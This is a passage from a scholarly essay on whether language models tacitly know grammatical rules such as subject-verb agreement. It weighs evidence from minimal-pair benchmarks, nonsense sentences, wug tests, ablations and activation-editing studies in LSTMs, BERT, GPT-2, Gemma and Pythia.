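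The state must also affect what the network does. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses that information. A researcher might likewise work out whether a subject is singular or plural from activations that later layers don't use. How the network uses a state also helps narrow down what the state means. If the score affects only the next verb, it may just mean that a plural verb is due. If it also makes "themselves" likelier than "itself" later in the sentence, it is more plausibly about the subject.

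Finally, it should be possible for the state to be wrong. When a model continues "the key to the cabinets" with "are", we may want to say that it represented a singular subject as plural. But if the state means whatever it correlates with, and attractors such as "cabinets" also trigger it, then it means something like "plural subject or plural attractor", and the model made no mistake in representing the input. One way to allow for mistakes is to appeal to function, as Millikan does. Hearts make noise, but their function is to pump blood, because that is why animals with hearts survived. Training likewise preserves a state because it improves the network's predictions. If the state did so by tracking subjects, then that is its function, and an attractor that triggers it causes a mistake.

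This answer depends on the network's training text. In the filtered Wikipedia text that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, the nearest noun and the subject almost always have the same number. Training on such text does little to make a state track one rather than the other, so its function would be largely indeterminate between them. In ordinary text, only the few sentences with attractors can determine which one the state has the function of tracking.

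The causal test doesn't require us to settle all of this, because a mechanism can embody the agreement rule without representing anything as a subject. But we do have to know which pattern the mechanism covers, and sentences with attractors are evidence about that as well as about meaning. Even then, some questions about meaning might remain. There may be no English sentence that distinguishes "plural subject" from "subject that takes a plural verb", and Quine would doubt that there is any fact about which of these the state means. This hardly matters for tacit knowledge of agreement, since the same mechanism chooses the same verbs on either description.

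## What minimal pairs and nonsense sentences show

Most studies of grammar in language models look only at outputs, because examining a model's internals is much more work. They usually test a model on minimal pairs, and the model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word, given the words before it. Consider "the keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "the keys to the cabinet is rusty". The first five words are the same in both, so they contribute the same factor, *q*. Suppose the model then gives "are" a probability of 0.2 and "is" a probability of 0.05, and gives "rusty" 0.001 after "are" and 0.002 after "is". The totals are

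*P*(… are rusty) = *q* × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002*q*

*P*(… is rusty) = *q* × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001*q*

The model passes because it gives the grammatical sentence twice the probability of the ungrammatical one. The correct verb form is four times as probable as the incorrect one, but the last word happens to be more probable in the ungrammatical sentence. Studies of agreement often compare only the two verb forms to avoid this effect.

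### Probability and grammaticality

A sentence's probability is not an obvious guide to whether it is grammatical. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although nobody was likely to say it. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why comparing pairs of sentences can still work. They treat the probability of a sentence as depending on how likely people are to want to express its message, and on whether they express it without a grammatical mistake.

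Let *P*(*m*) be the probability of the message, *ε* the chance of a mistake, and *K* the number of different mistakes a writer could make at any point. On their assumptions, the two members of a good minimal pair have roughly these probabilities:

- Grammatical: *P*(*m*) × (1 − *ε*)
- Ungrammatical, with one mistake: *P*(*m*) × *ε*(1 − *ε*)/*K*

Both sentences express the same message, so *P*(*m*) cancels, and the grammatical sentence is *K*/*ε* times as probable. If writers make a mistake one time in a hundred and there are ten possible mistakes, the ratio is 1,000.

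Comparing probabilities is less informative when the two sentences have different messages. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". Given the figures above, we should expect this if people are more than 1,000 times as likely to write about one moon as about several. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-2 has the agreement rule. A fair test would pair "The moons emerge" with "The moons emerges".

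Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without having another one to compare it with. They argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. No such threshold exists. When Hu and colleagues pooled sentences without pairing them, their best measure scored only 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Hu and colleagues had predicted this, since unpaired sentences express very different messages.

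This seems a good reply for testing models. It does mean that the probability a model assigns to a sentence is not a judgment of whether the sentence is grammatical. But tacit knowledge doesn't require such a judgment, and a model that passes many well-matched pairs must have something inside it that responds to the difference between the two sentences in each pair.

### BLiMP

The best-known collection of such pairs is BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). Linguists wrote templates, and a program filled them with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The collection has 67 types of pair, with 1,000 examples of each, and covers twelve areas of grammar. One pair on agreement, for example, consists of "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

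Some of the first results are given below as percentages of pairs. The 5-gram model is a simple program that predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from a large corpus.

| | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve areas | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Agreement of words like "themselves" | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Limits on forming questions | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

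GPT-2 was close to people on agreement and well behind them on questions such as "Which is John fixing bikes?" Llama-3-70B, released in 2024, has over 500 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 that Hu and colleagues tested, but they report that both models chose the grammatical sentence in roughly 80% of standard minimal pairs. Researchers still use BLiMP, for instance in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026). However, the test requires a model's probabilities for whole sentences, which outsiders often can't get for commercial systems. Much stronger models have also appeared since Llama 3, so the 80% figure doesn't establish the limit of what current systems can do.

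A model could also score well on BLiMP's agreement pairs without any notion of a subject. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, noticed that the subject comes immediately before the verb in four of the six types of pair. In the other two, an attractor comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore pass all six by making the verb agree with the first noun.

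They then wrote a simple rule for every type of pair in BLiMP, using only word order or the presence of a particular word. These rules chose the grammatical sentence 84.35% of the time on average, and got 14 of the 67 types entirely right. On Zorro, a similar collection with simpler vocabulary, such rules scored 93.97%. One Zorro rule accepts whichever sentence contains "more" or "fewer".

The 84.35% is higher than GPT-2's original score, but the comparison somewhat favors the rules. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues had seen the pairs and could write a separate rule for each type, whereas a language model has to handle all 67 types with what it learned from ordinary text. They don't claim that models use rules like theirs. But their result shows that such rules can produce a good BLiMP score, so we can't infer from the score alone that a model has the grammatical rules.

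We can do better by choosing sentences on which the crude rules fail. These openings show what each of three rules would predict:

| Opening | Nearest noun | First noun | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| the key to the cabinets | are | is | is |
| according to the neighbours, the key | is | are | is |
| according to the neighbours, the key to the cabinets | are | are | is |

A model that reliably preferred "is" in openings like the third would not be using either crude rule, but it might be using another, such as "agree with the first noun after the comma". Each new kind of sentence excludes the crude rules that get it wrong, but a critic can usually think of another that gets it right. The critic's rules become more complicated as the tests accumulate, and eventually it is more plausible that the model has something like the subject rule. This is still a judgment about plausibility, and it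 depends on results from many kinds of sentence rather than a high average on a few.

### The wug test and nonsense sentences

A model could also pass by remembering phrases such as "the keys are" that appeared many times in its training text. Berko's study of children, the source of "ricked", avoided this problem by using invented words. In its best-known question, she showed children a drawing of an invented creature, called it a "wug", and asked what two of them were called. As *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) explains, speakers choose the plural ending of such a word from its last sound alone, so they can't be retrieving the plural from memory.

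Words like "wug" are awkward to use with language models, which may have a fixed vocabulary. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, used real words in nonsensical combinations instead. They took sentences from grammatically annotated texts in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, choosing those in which at least three words separated two words that had to agree. They then made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same category and form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model should give "finds" a higher probability than "find" here, though it can't have learned from experience which verb follows such a combination of words.

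Gulordava and colleagues used LSTMs, an older design that Linzen and colleagues had also used. Linzen and colleagues found that LSTMs learned agreement well when trained specifically to predict the number of a verb, but made many more mistakes when trained only to predict the next word. They concluded that predicting words doesn't teach a network enough about syntax. Gulordava and colleagues trained their LSTMs on 90 million words and punctuation marks of Wikipedia in each language and chose the settings more carefully. Their networks did much better on the same English sentences, so the earlier failure was specific to the networks Linzen and colleagues had trained.

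The scores, in percentages, were as follows.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| 5-gram model, nonsense sentences | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

Gulordava and colleagues also gave the Italian sentences to native speakers, who chose the right form in 94.5% of the originals and 88.4% of the nonsense versions. Without help from meaning, people lost about six percentage points, almost as much as the network did. They also shared some of its mistakes. In a phrase that translates as "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both people and the network tended to make "pedestrian" agree with "rules" instead of "orchard". The human scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers discarded anyone who got more than 20% of a separate set of sentences wrong.

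These results rule out a list of memorised sentences, because such a list wouldn't include a sentence that nobody has written. The failure of the 5-gram model also shows that counts of short word sequences aren't enough. But the results don't rule out a shallow rule about kinds of word, such as "agree with the first noun". The test also didn't always require a network to keep track of distant words. An LSTM that could see only five words at a time still scored 85.7% on the Russian nonsense sentences, three points below the full network. The English evidence is thin, since it rests on 41 original sentences of two types. On the type in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% on the originals to 68.7% on the nonsense versions.

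### When the words matter

BERT, a transformer from 2018, fills in a missing word using the words on both sides of it. Yoav Goldberg found that it made the wrong choice in only 17% of the nonsense sentences from Gulordava and colleagues. In *Does BERT really agree?* (2022), Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau made the test harder. They generated 10,000 nonsense sentences for each of several structures and gave any noun between the subject and the verb the opposite number from the subject.

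BERT did well on nonsense sentences without an attractor, such as "the window fails". When an attractor came between the subject and the verb, as in "the gift in the origins reflects", its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it handled meaningful sentences of the same structure well. Lasri and colleagues then took real sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word at a time. Replacing the subject had little effect, but replacing words close to the verb could hurt its performance much more, even if those words belonged to another clause and had no bearing on agreement. BERT also often did better on sentences from Wikipedia, which was part of its training text, than on new meaningful sentences.

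A speaker who had the subject rule and no distractions would not be affected by such replacements. The result is therefore evidence that part of BERT's success with attractors came from familiar combinations of words. This evidence is weaker because Lasri and colleagues did not test people on their sentences, and the Italian speakers in the earlier study also did worse on nonsense with attractors. Some of the sentences also seem to be faulty. One published example is "the decrees the cage examine happen", where "examine" should be "examines". If many sentences had such errors, they would partly explain BERT's low scores, but not its failure on simpler sentences like the one about the gift.

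For *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021), Wei, Garrette and colleagues trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia, so they knew exactly which words the models had seen. They combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames into more than seven million nonsense sentences, such as "the sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". BERT's error rate was 17.6% when the subject and verb had never occurred together in a training sentence, against 15.6% when they had. A program that only stored which subjects go with which verbs would have to guess on the new combinations and would get half of them wrong. The result therefore rules out a memorized list of word pairs, as well as a memorized list of sentences, as the main explanation of BERT's performance.

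But BERT's error rate depended heavily on how common each verb form was. In Wikipedia, "combat" appears 102 times as often as "combats", partly because "combat" is also a noun. On nonsense sentences, BERT made mistakes 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one. Wei and colleagues confirmed that frequency was a cause by training more copies of BERT on text in which they controlled how often 60 verbs appeared in each form.

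Wei and colleagues considered three explanations of BERT's performance on subject-verb agreement. BERT might be an ideal rule-follower, which the frequency effects rule out. It might only know about particular words, which its success with new combinations rules out. Or it might apply the agreement rule correctly but sometimes misclassify a word as singular or plural. The third explanation fits the mistakes BERT makes with verbs that are rare in both forms. A small classifier they trained on BERT's activations also had trouble telling whether these verbs were singular or plural. Such mistakes needn't count against tacit knowledge of the rule, because a person can know that verbs agree with their subjects and still be wrong about whether an unfamiliar verb is singular or plural.

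The same explanation doesn't fit the mistakes with lopsided verbs like "combat". The classifier could usually tell which form was singular, yet BERT often chose the more common form anyway. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT had the rule and a preference for common words overrode it, or whether it had no rule for these verbs. Research on children gives some support to the first possibility, because children also sometimes replace a rare form with a common one, and few people would conclude that they lack the rule. Either way, the rule alone doesn't determine BERT's choice.

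Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also found that models were sensitive to word choice. They used sentences that linguists had written by hand, with each structure appearing in eight versions with different words. People's ratings of the eight varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, while the scores of the most consistent neural model varied by 0.451. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sentence's probability depends on its message. The eight versions have different messages, so their probabilities should vary even in a model with a perfect grammar.

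### Rules or analogy

Success with new words may not require a rule. Someone who has never heard "wugs" might say it because "wug" sounds like "bug" and "mug", and she remembers "bugs" and "mugs". When a pattern has few exceptions, as agreement does, a rule and an analogy give the same answers. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, therefore studied a more varied pattern, the nouns that English forms from adjectives. Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", and those in "-ish" take "-ness". Those in "-ive" and "-ous" may take either, as in "sensitivity" and "attractiveness".

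They invented 50 adjectives with each of the four endings and recorded which noun GPT-J gave the higher probability. GPT-J is a language model whose training text is public, so they could train two simpler programs on the relevant words from the same text. One was Albright and Hayes's rule-learning program. The other stores every example and chooses the ending whose stored examples are most similar, in total, to the new word. They ran each program in two versions, one that counted every occurrence of a word and one that counted each word once.

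The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the programs can disagree. The strongest rule that applies to it adds "-ity" to adjectives ending in "-tive", which gives "pepulativity". But among the most similar words, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the analogy program that counts every occurrence chooses "pepulativeness", as GPT-J did. This table shows how often the programs chose the same form as GPT-J.

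| Ending | Better of the two rule programs | Analogy, counting every occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

Analogy has only a small advantage on the two variable endings. On "-ive" the difference isn't statistically significant, and on both endings even the analogy program mispredicts about 30% of GPT-J's choices. Analogy describes GPT-J slightly better than one particular set of rules does, but that doesn't show that GPT-J works by analogy.

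Hofmann and colleagues also argue that if GPT-J formed nouns with regular endings, such as "selfishness", by rule, it shouldn't matter how often it had seen them. But GPT-J preferred the real noun over the alternative more strongly for common nouns than for rare ones, whatever the ending. They conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule.

That is too strong. A network could have one mechanism that makes "-ness" more probable after every adjective in "-ish", and also a store of words it has often seen, which makes the common ones more probable still. Its preferences would then vary with frequency in the way Hofmann and colleagues observed. Their evidence does count against a rule alone producing the regular nouns. But Davies's test requires only a causal common factor, which can operate alongside other causes. If GPT-J had only stored examples, it would be like the program that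 copies the verb from the nearest stored opening, and would fail the test. We would expect the preferences Hofmann and colleagues measured whether GPT-J has only stored examples or also has the common mechanism.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the invented nouns. The program that matched the speakers best was again an analogy program, but this time the version that counted each word once. It agreed with them on 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" ones. GPT-4, a much larger model than GPT-J, agreed with them on only 44% and 40%. If this is right, speakers may have no rule for these nouns either, and the models differ from them mainly in giving too much weight to common words. The finding can't be extended to syntax without further evidence, because the researchers chose word formation for its irregularity.

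Newer versions of the wug test support the same conclusion, but they don't settle whether models use rules. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) asked for the plurals of 30 invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Models did better in languages with more speakers, not in those with simpler grammar. Presumably widely spoken languages supply more training text, which would help both a system that learns rules and one that stores examples. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) gave small networks two forms of an invented Spanish verb and asked for a third, then compared their answers with those of 107 Spanish speakers. The networks had learned the pattern from real verbs, but none extended it to the invented ones as the speakers did. A system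 can therefore learn a pattern for the verbs in its training text without generalising it as speakers do, whether speakers use a rule or an analogy.

### Grammars with equal scores

Even a perfect score on every possible pair would not answer Quine's challenge. Suppose that a model of the toy language of dogs and cats chooses each word with a probability of ½. If it is built on Grammar 1, it chooses a noun and then a predicate, so "dogs chase cats" has a probability of ½ × (½ × ½) = ⅛. If it is built on Grammar 2, it chooses an opening and then a noun, so the sentence has a probability of (½ × ½) × ½ = ⅛. Both models also give each of the other seven sentences a probability of ⅛ and every other string a probability of zero.

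The two models would pass and fail the same tests, however precisely the tests compare probabilities. But they would differ in whether the state that several sentences share corresponds to "chase cats" or "dogs chase." To detect that difference, an experimenter has to change something inside the model and see which sentences are affected.

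## Interventions on subject-verb agreement in language models

Researchers often study a language model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about a sentence from the model's activations. If a probe can detect from the activations at "keys" that the subject is plural, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it to choose the verb. Another probe could probably detect that the word begins with "k", and the model doesn't choose "are" for that reason. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) points out that a probe may also learn to do the task itself. For example, activations that only identify the word "keys" would be enough for a classifier that had learned which nouns are plural.

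An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter changes some activations while keeping the words the same, and checks whether the verb changes. Experimenters mostly use two kinds of intervention. An ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero. An interchange intervention gives the component the value it has for a different input.

Ablation alone can wrongly suggest that a unit encodes grammatical number. Suppose a unit has the same value for every sentence, and later layers can't work without it. Ablating it would ruin the model's agreement, even though the unit carries no information about number. An interchange intervention that replaced the unit's value for "the key" with its value for "the keys" would change nothing, because the two values are the same.

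### Total and indirect effects

Finlayson and colleagues defined two measures of what an intervention does to agreement. Both use a ratio of the model's probabilities for the two verb forms. For an opening with a singular subject, such as "the key to the cabinets", the ratio is

*y* = *P*(are) / *P*(is)

A value below 1 means that the model prefers the correct form. They then swap the number of the subject, which gives "the keys to the cabinets", and calculate the same ratio again. The total effect is

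total effect = *y*(swapped) / *y*(original) − 1

For the indirect effect of a neuron, they keep the original opening but give that one neuron the value it has for the swapped opening:

indirect effect = *y*(original, with the neuron's swapped value) / *y*(original) − 1

Here is a small case with invented probabilities.

| Opening | *P*(are) | *P*(is) | *y* | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key to the cabinets | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | |
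| the keys to the cabinets | 0.18 | 0.02 | 9 | total: 89 |
| the key to the cabinets, with one neuron's value from "the keys to the cabinets" | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.2 | indirect: 1 |

Swapping the subject multiplies the ratio by 90, and changing the neuron doubles it. Seven neurons that each doubled the ratio independently would together multiply it by 128, although their indirect effects would add up to only 7. So a neuron with a small effect on its own may belong to a group with a very large effect.

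A general bias towards one verb form does not change the total effect. If a model made "are" nine times as probable as "is" after every subject, the ratio would be 9 both times and the total effect would be zero. But the published figures are averages over many sentences, so a few openings after which a model makes the correct verb form almost certain can raise them a great deal.

### One mechanism or several

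Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, had earlier used ablation to search for number information in the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, which has 1,300 units in two layers. They set each unit's activation to zero in turn and measured the network's accuracy on agreement. They generated the test sentences from short lists of words, including 20 nouns and 15 verbs.

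Two units had an unusually large effect. The table shows the network's accuracy as a percentage, with a dash where ablation lowered it by less than ten points.

| Sentence type | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet the guy | 100 | – | – |
| the boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet the guy | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
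| the boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boy near the car greets the guy | 99.2 | – | – |

Without unit 776, the network's agreement accuracy falls to chance when a plural subject has a singular attractor. Unit 988 plays the same role for singular subjects. Under Evans's test, we would expect this kind of loss if the network uses shared states, but not if it has a separate mechanism for each noun.

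Neither unit 776 nor unit 988 is needed when the verb directly follows its subject. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that carry the number of the most recent noun. Ablating these ten lowered accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units. So the network contains something like both the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule. They also noticed, but did not measure, that units 776 and 988 were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb. This looks like a simple version of Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, in which the network has the right information but another process interferes.

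They also found evidence of how the network keeps track of the subject. Each unit in an LSTM has a memory cell, which the network updates at every word:

new value = *f* × old value + *i* × candidate value

The network recalculates *f* and *i*, which lie between 0 and 1, at each word. If *f* is 1 and *i* is 0, the cell keeps "plural" from "boys" while the network processes "near the car". If *f* is 0 and *i* is 1, "singular" from "car" replaces it. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject until the verb, even when two other nouns and verbs come in between, and then its activity drops sharply. Its unusually strong connections to the two number units push *f* towards 1 and *i* towards 0, so it seems to keep the stored number from being replaced before the verb arrives.

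The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct because it comes mainly from the unit's activity and weights. Ablating it together with other units that track sentence structure did lower accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun. Ablating a number unit reduced the network to guessing, but ablating unit 1150 alone didn't do so consistently, so other units probably help. The study gives good evidence of a common cause for agreement at a distance, and some evidence that the network finds the subject in a general way. It also counts against a single common cause for all agreement.

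Finlayson and colleagues reached a similar result for transformers. They tested Transformer-XL, XLNet and five sizes of GPT-2 on 300 openings for each of six sentence structures. When the verb directly followed its subject, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000. These effects were close to zero in models with random weights, so they came from training, not the network's design.

They then measured the indirect effect of each neuron and looked at the top 5% in every layer. When the verb came directly after the subject, GPT-2's indirect effects grew towards the highest layers. When even one adverb came between them, as in "the kids gently admire", the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, and fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same pattern, but XLNet's effects were distributed across its layers in a similar way for every structure.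 They concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent.

A different profile may not mean that the network chooses the verb differently. When the subject is the last word of the opening, the network predicts the verb from the activations at the subject. When another word comes between the subject and the verb, attention first has to bring the subject's number to that word. This extra step might change the profile even if the network then chose the verb in the same way.

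The overlap between neurons is more relevant to the causal test. In one layer of GPT-2 Medium, the most influential neurons for two structures overlapped more when the structures were grammatically more alike. Two random sets, each containing 5% of the neurons, would share only about 5% of their members. This evidence is weakened by the choice of layer, which was chosen because it best fitted the prediction. XLNet had less overlap than the other two models despite its uniform profile, which is hard to reconcile with its having one mechanism. On this evidence, the structures share some of their causes, but we can't say that one mechanism serves them all.

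### Editing what the network encodes

To apply the subject rule, a model also has to work out which noun is the subject. In "the skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" comes after the relative clause "the officers love" and agrees with "skater". A model that wrongly placed the verb inside the clause should make it agree with "officers". Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tested whether BERT uses information about whether a word is inside a relative clause by changing that information.

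They trained classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Each classifier gives a direction in activation space, like the one that separated plural from singular nouns in the made-up four-noun table. For BERT-base, they used eight directions in a space of 768 dimensions. The training sentences had only past-tense verbs, which don't show number, so the directions were unlikely to carry information about agreement. They then left a gap for the verb in new sentences and moved the activations at the gap along these directions, to make the verb look as if it were inside or outside the clause.

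They measured the probability of error, which is the wrong form's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". It was about 8% before the edit. Making the verb look as if it was inside the clause raised the error probability by up to 14 percentage points. Making the verb look as if it was outside lowered the error probability by up to 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. On sentences that BERT had got wrong before the edit, the reduction was up to 16 points.

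The edits made no significant difference when the two nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. Edits along ten random sets of directions had very small effects, and these didn't fit the predicted pattern. Directions from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well. This suggests that BERT-base marks the end of different types of relative clause in partly the same way, and so has a partly general way of finding the subject. But the model still usually chose the right verb after the edit, so either the edit missed part of this marking or BERT had other ways to find the subject.

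The study also shows why probes aren't enough to establish that a network uses information. The classifiers could identify the words inside a relative clause in every layer of BERT-base, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. The other layers contained the information, but there was no sign that the network used it for agreement.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, obtained a much larger effect by editing number itself. They found eight directions in BERT-base that separate singular subjects from plural ones. If **h** is the list of activations for a word and *λ*₁ to *λ*₈ are its scores along the directions **b**₁ to **b**₈, the edited activations are

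**h**′ = **h** − *α*(*λ*₁**b**₁ + … + *λ*₈**b**₈)

Setting *α* to 1 makes every score zero, which erases the number information. Setting it to 2 reverses the sign of every score, as in the earlier example, where the score of "keys" went from 2 to −2. Their main results use *α* = 5, which multiplies each score by −4. The score of "keys" would then become −8, while singular nouns in that example score −2.

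Without any intervention, BERT chose correctly between "is" and "are" in 91.7% of sentences. After an edit to the representation of every word in layer 8 of 12, it chose incorrectly in 84.6%. If the edit had only destroyed the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, BERT would have been wrong about half the time, so the edit must have supplied the opposite grammatical number.

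Editing every word also reverses the number of any attractor, so a model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would give the wrong verb too. Another result excludes this explanation. In sentences such as "the author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the number of the subject, and editing that word alone, in any of the lower layers, brought accuracy close to zero. In "the author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and editing "author" alone had no effect. BERT represented the number in more than one place, which is one reason a failed intervention doesn't show that a component plays no part.

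As controls, Hao and Linzen edited words other than nouns and verbs. Edits along the number directions didn't make BERT any worse at predicting those words, but edits along eight random directions increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 52.8 on average. Hao and Linzen also repeated the main experiment on 25 copies of BERT with different random starting weights and got similar results.

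Of these studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that a network uses a linear code for number to choose the verb. The same eight directions worked for different subjects, as a reply to Davies requires. In the highest layers, however, directions from the subject's position no longer had any effect, and Hao and Linzen had to find new ones at the verb's position. Those reduced accuracy to 7.6%. This is no objection if the network passes information about number from the subject's position to the verb's. But all the sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, and the only verbs were "is" and "are", so the experiment can't show that the same mechanism chooses between "greet" and "greets".

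### One signal for two languages

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced agreement through Google's Gemma 2B, which predicts the next word, as the models behind chatbots do, instead of filling gaps like BERT. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and moved activations from one sentence to the other, one component at a time. The subject's number reached the position before the verb mainly through one attention head in layer 13. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a layer performs side by side.

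This head's output varied along a single direction according to whether the subject was singular or plural. One neuron in the same layer multiplied that output by its own weights and summed the results. The total was positive for plural subjects, which made forms like "are" and "were" more probable, and negative for singular subjects, which made "is", "has" and "was" more probable. The earlier reply to Davies depended on a unit of this kind.

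The same head also had the largest effect in Spanish sentences. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found with English sentences to the head's output while the model processed Spanish sentences. This made the model prefer the plural verb after singular subjects, and subtracting the direction made it prefer the singular verb after plural subjects. In one example, the ten most probable next words included "es" and "era" ("is" and "was") before the edit, and "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were") after it.

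This is good evidence that one signal serves both languages, but the parts of the model that respond to it differ somewhat between them. A later layer contributes more in Spanish than in English, and it contains a neuron that is active only after plural subjects and favours plural verbs in several languages other than English. The check for side effects was less demanding than Hao and Linzen's, since it showed only that the most probable words other than verbs stayed mostly the same. The verbs were again limited, this time to forms of "be" and "have" and their Spanish equivalents.

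Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar arrangement in Gemma 7B and the newer Gemma 2 2B, each with one main attention head in a different place. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb's number only when the subject was plural. All three models come from one family, and as the researchers acknowledge, we can learn little about more distant languages from two as close as English and Spanish.

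### Sparse features

Neurons are awkward units for this research because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a very long list:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + …

Here **x** is the list of activations, **b** is a constant, each **v** is a feature, and most of the amounts *f* are zero for any particular word. Researchers using this method first examine which features matter for agreement and then try to say what each one responds to, rather than deciding beforehand to look for number.

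Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the method to Pythia-70M, a model with only about 70 million parameters. They looked for circuits, which are sets of components that can do a task when the experimenters neutralise everything else. To neutralise a feature, they set it to its average value. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right verb that the circuit preserves:

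faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

"Nothing" is the preference that remains when they neutralise every component. If the full model scores 4, "nothing" scores 0 and the circuit scores 0.84, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.84/4 = 0.21.

The most closely examined circuit, for agreement across a relative clause, has 86 parts. Some features detect the number of the subject, others detect the start of the clause, and others favour singular or plural verbs. With a looser threshold, feature circuits of fewer than 100 parts preserved most of the model's performance on average over four structures, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 parts to preserve half. But the 86-part circuit, the one that could be described in words, accounts for only about a fifth of the model's preference, so much of the mechanism remains unexplained.

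The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase, such as "near the cars", shared over 85% of their features. They overlapped less with the circuit for adjacent subjects and verbs, although it also contained many of the same number features. These results fit the earlier findings in LSTMs and GPT-2. They are also directly relevant to the causal test, since the same features help explain agreement in two structures that look quite different.

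However, two circuits may differ in their parts only because of sampling noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 circuits for agreement, from five models, five sets of nouns and three samples of sentences for each set. On average, the circuits kept between 89.5% and 93.8% of the original model's accuracy. Circuits for common and rare nouns differed in their connections about as much as circuits from two samples of the same kind of noun. The lower overlap that Marks and colleagues found for adjacent subjects is therefore hard to interpret without a similar baseline.

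Testing whether a circuit found on one structure works on another is more informative. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this with Pythia models of several sizes, each trained from several random starting points. It finds circuits using sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tests them on sentences with relative clauses and on sentences with nothing between subject and verb. The vocabulary is still narrow, limited to nouns and verbs that the model treats as single tokens.

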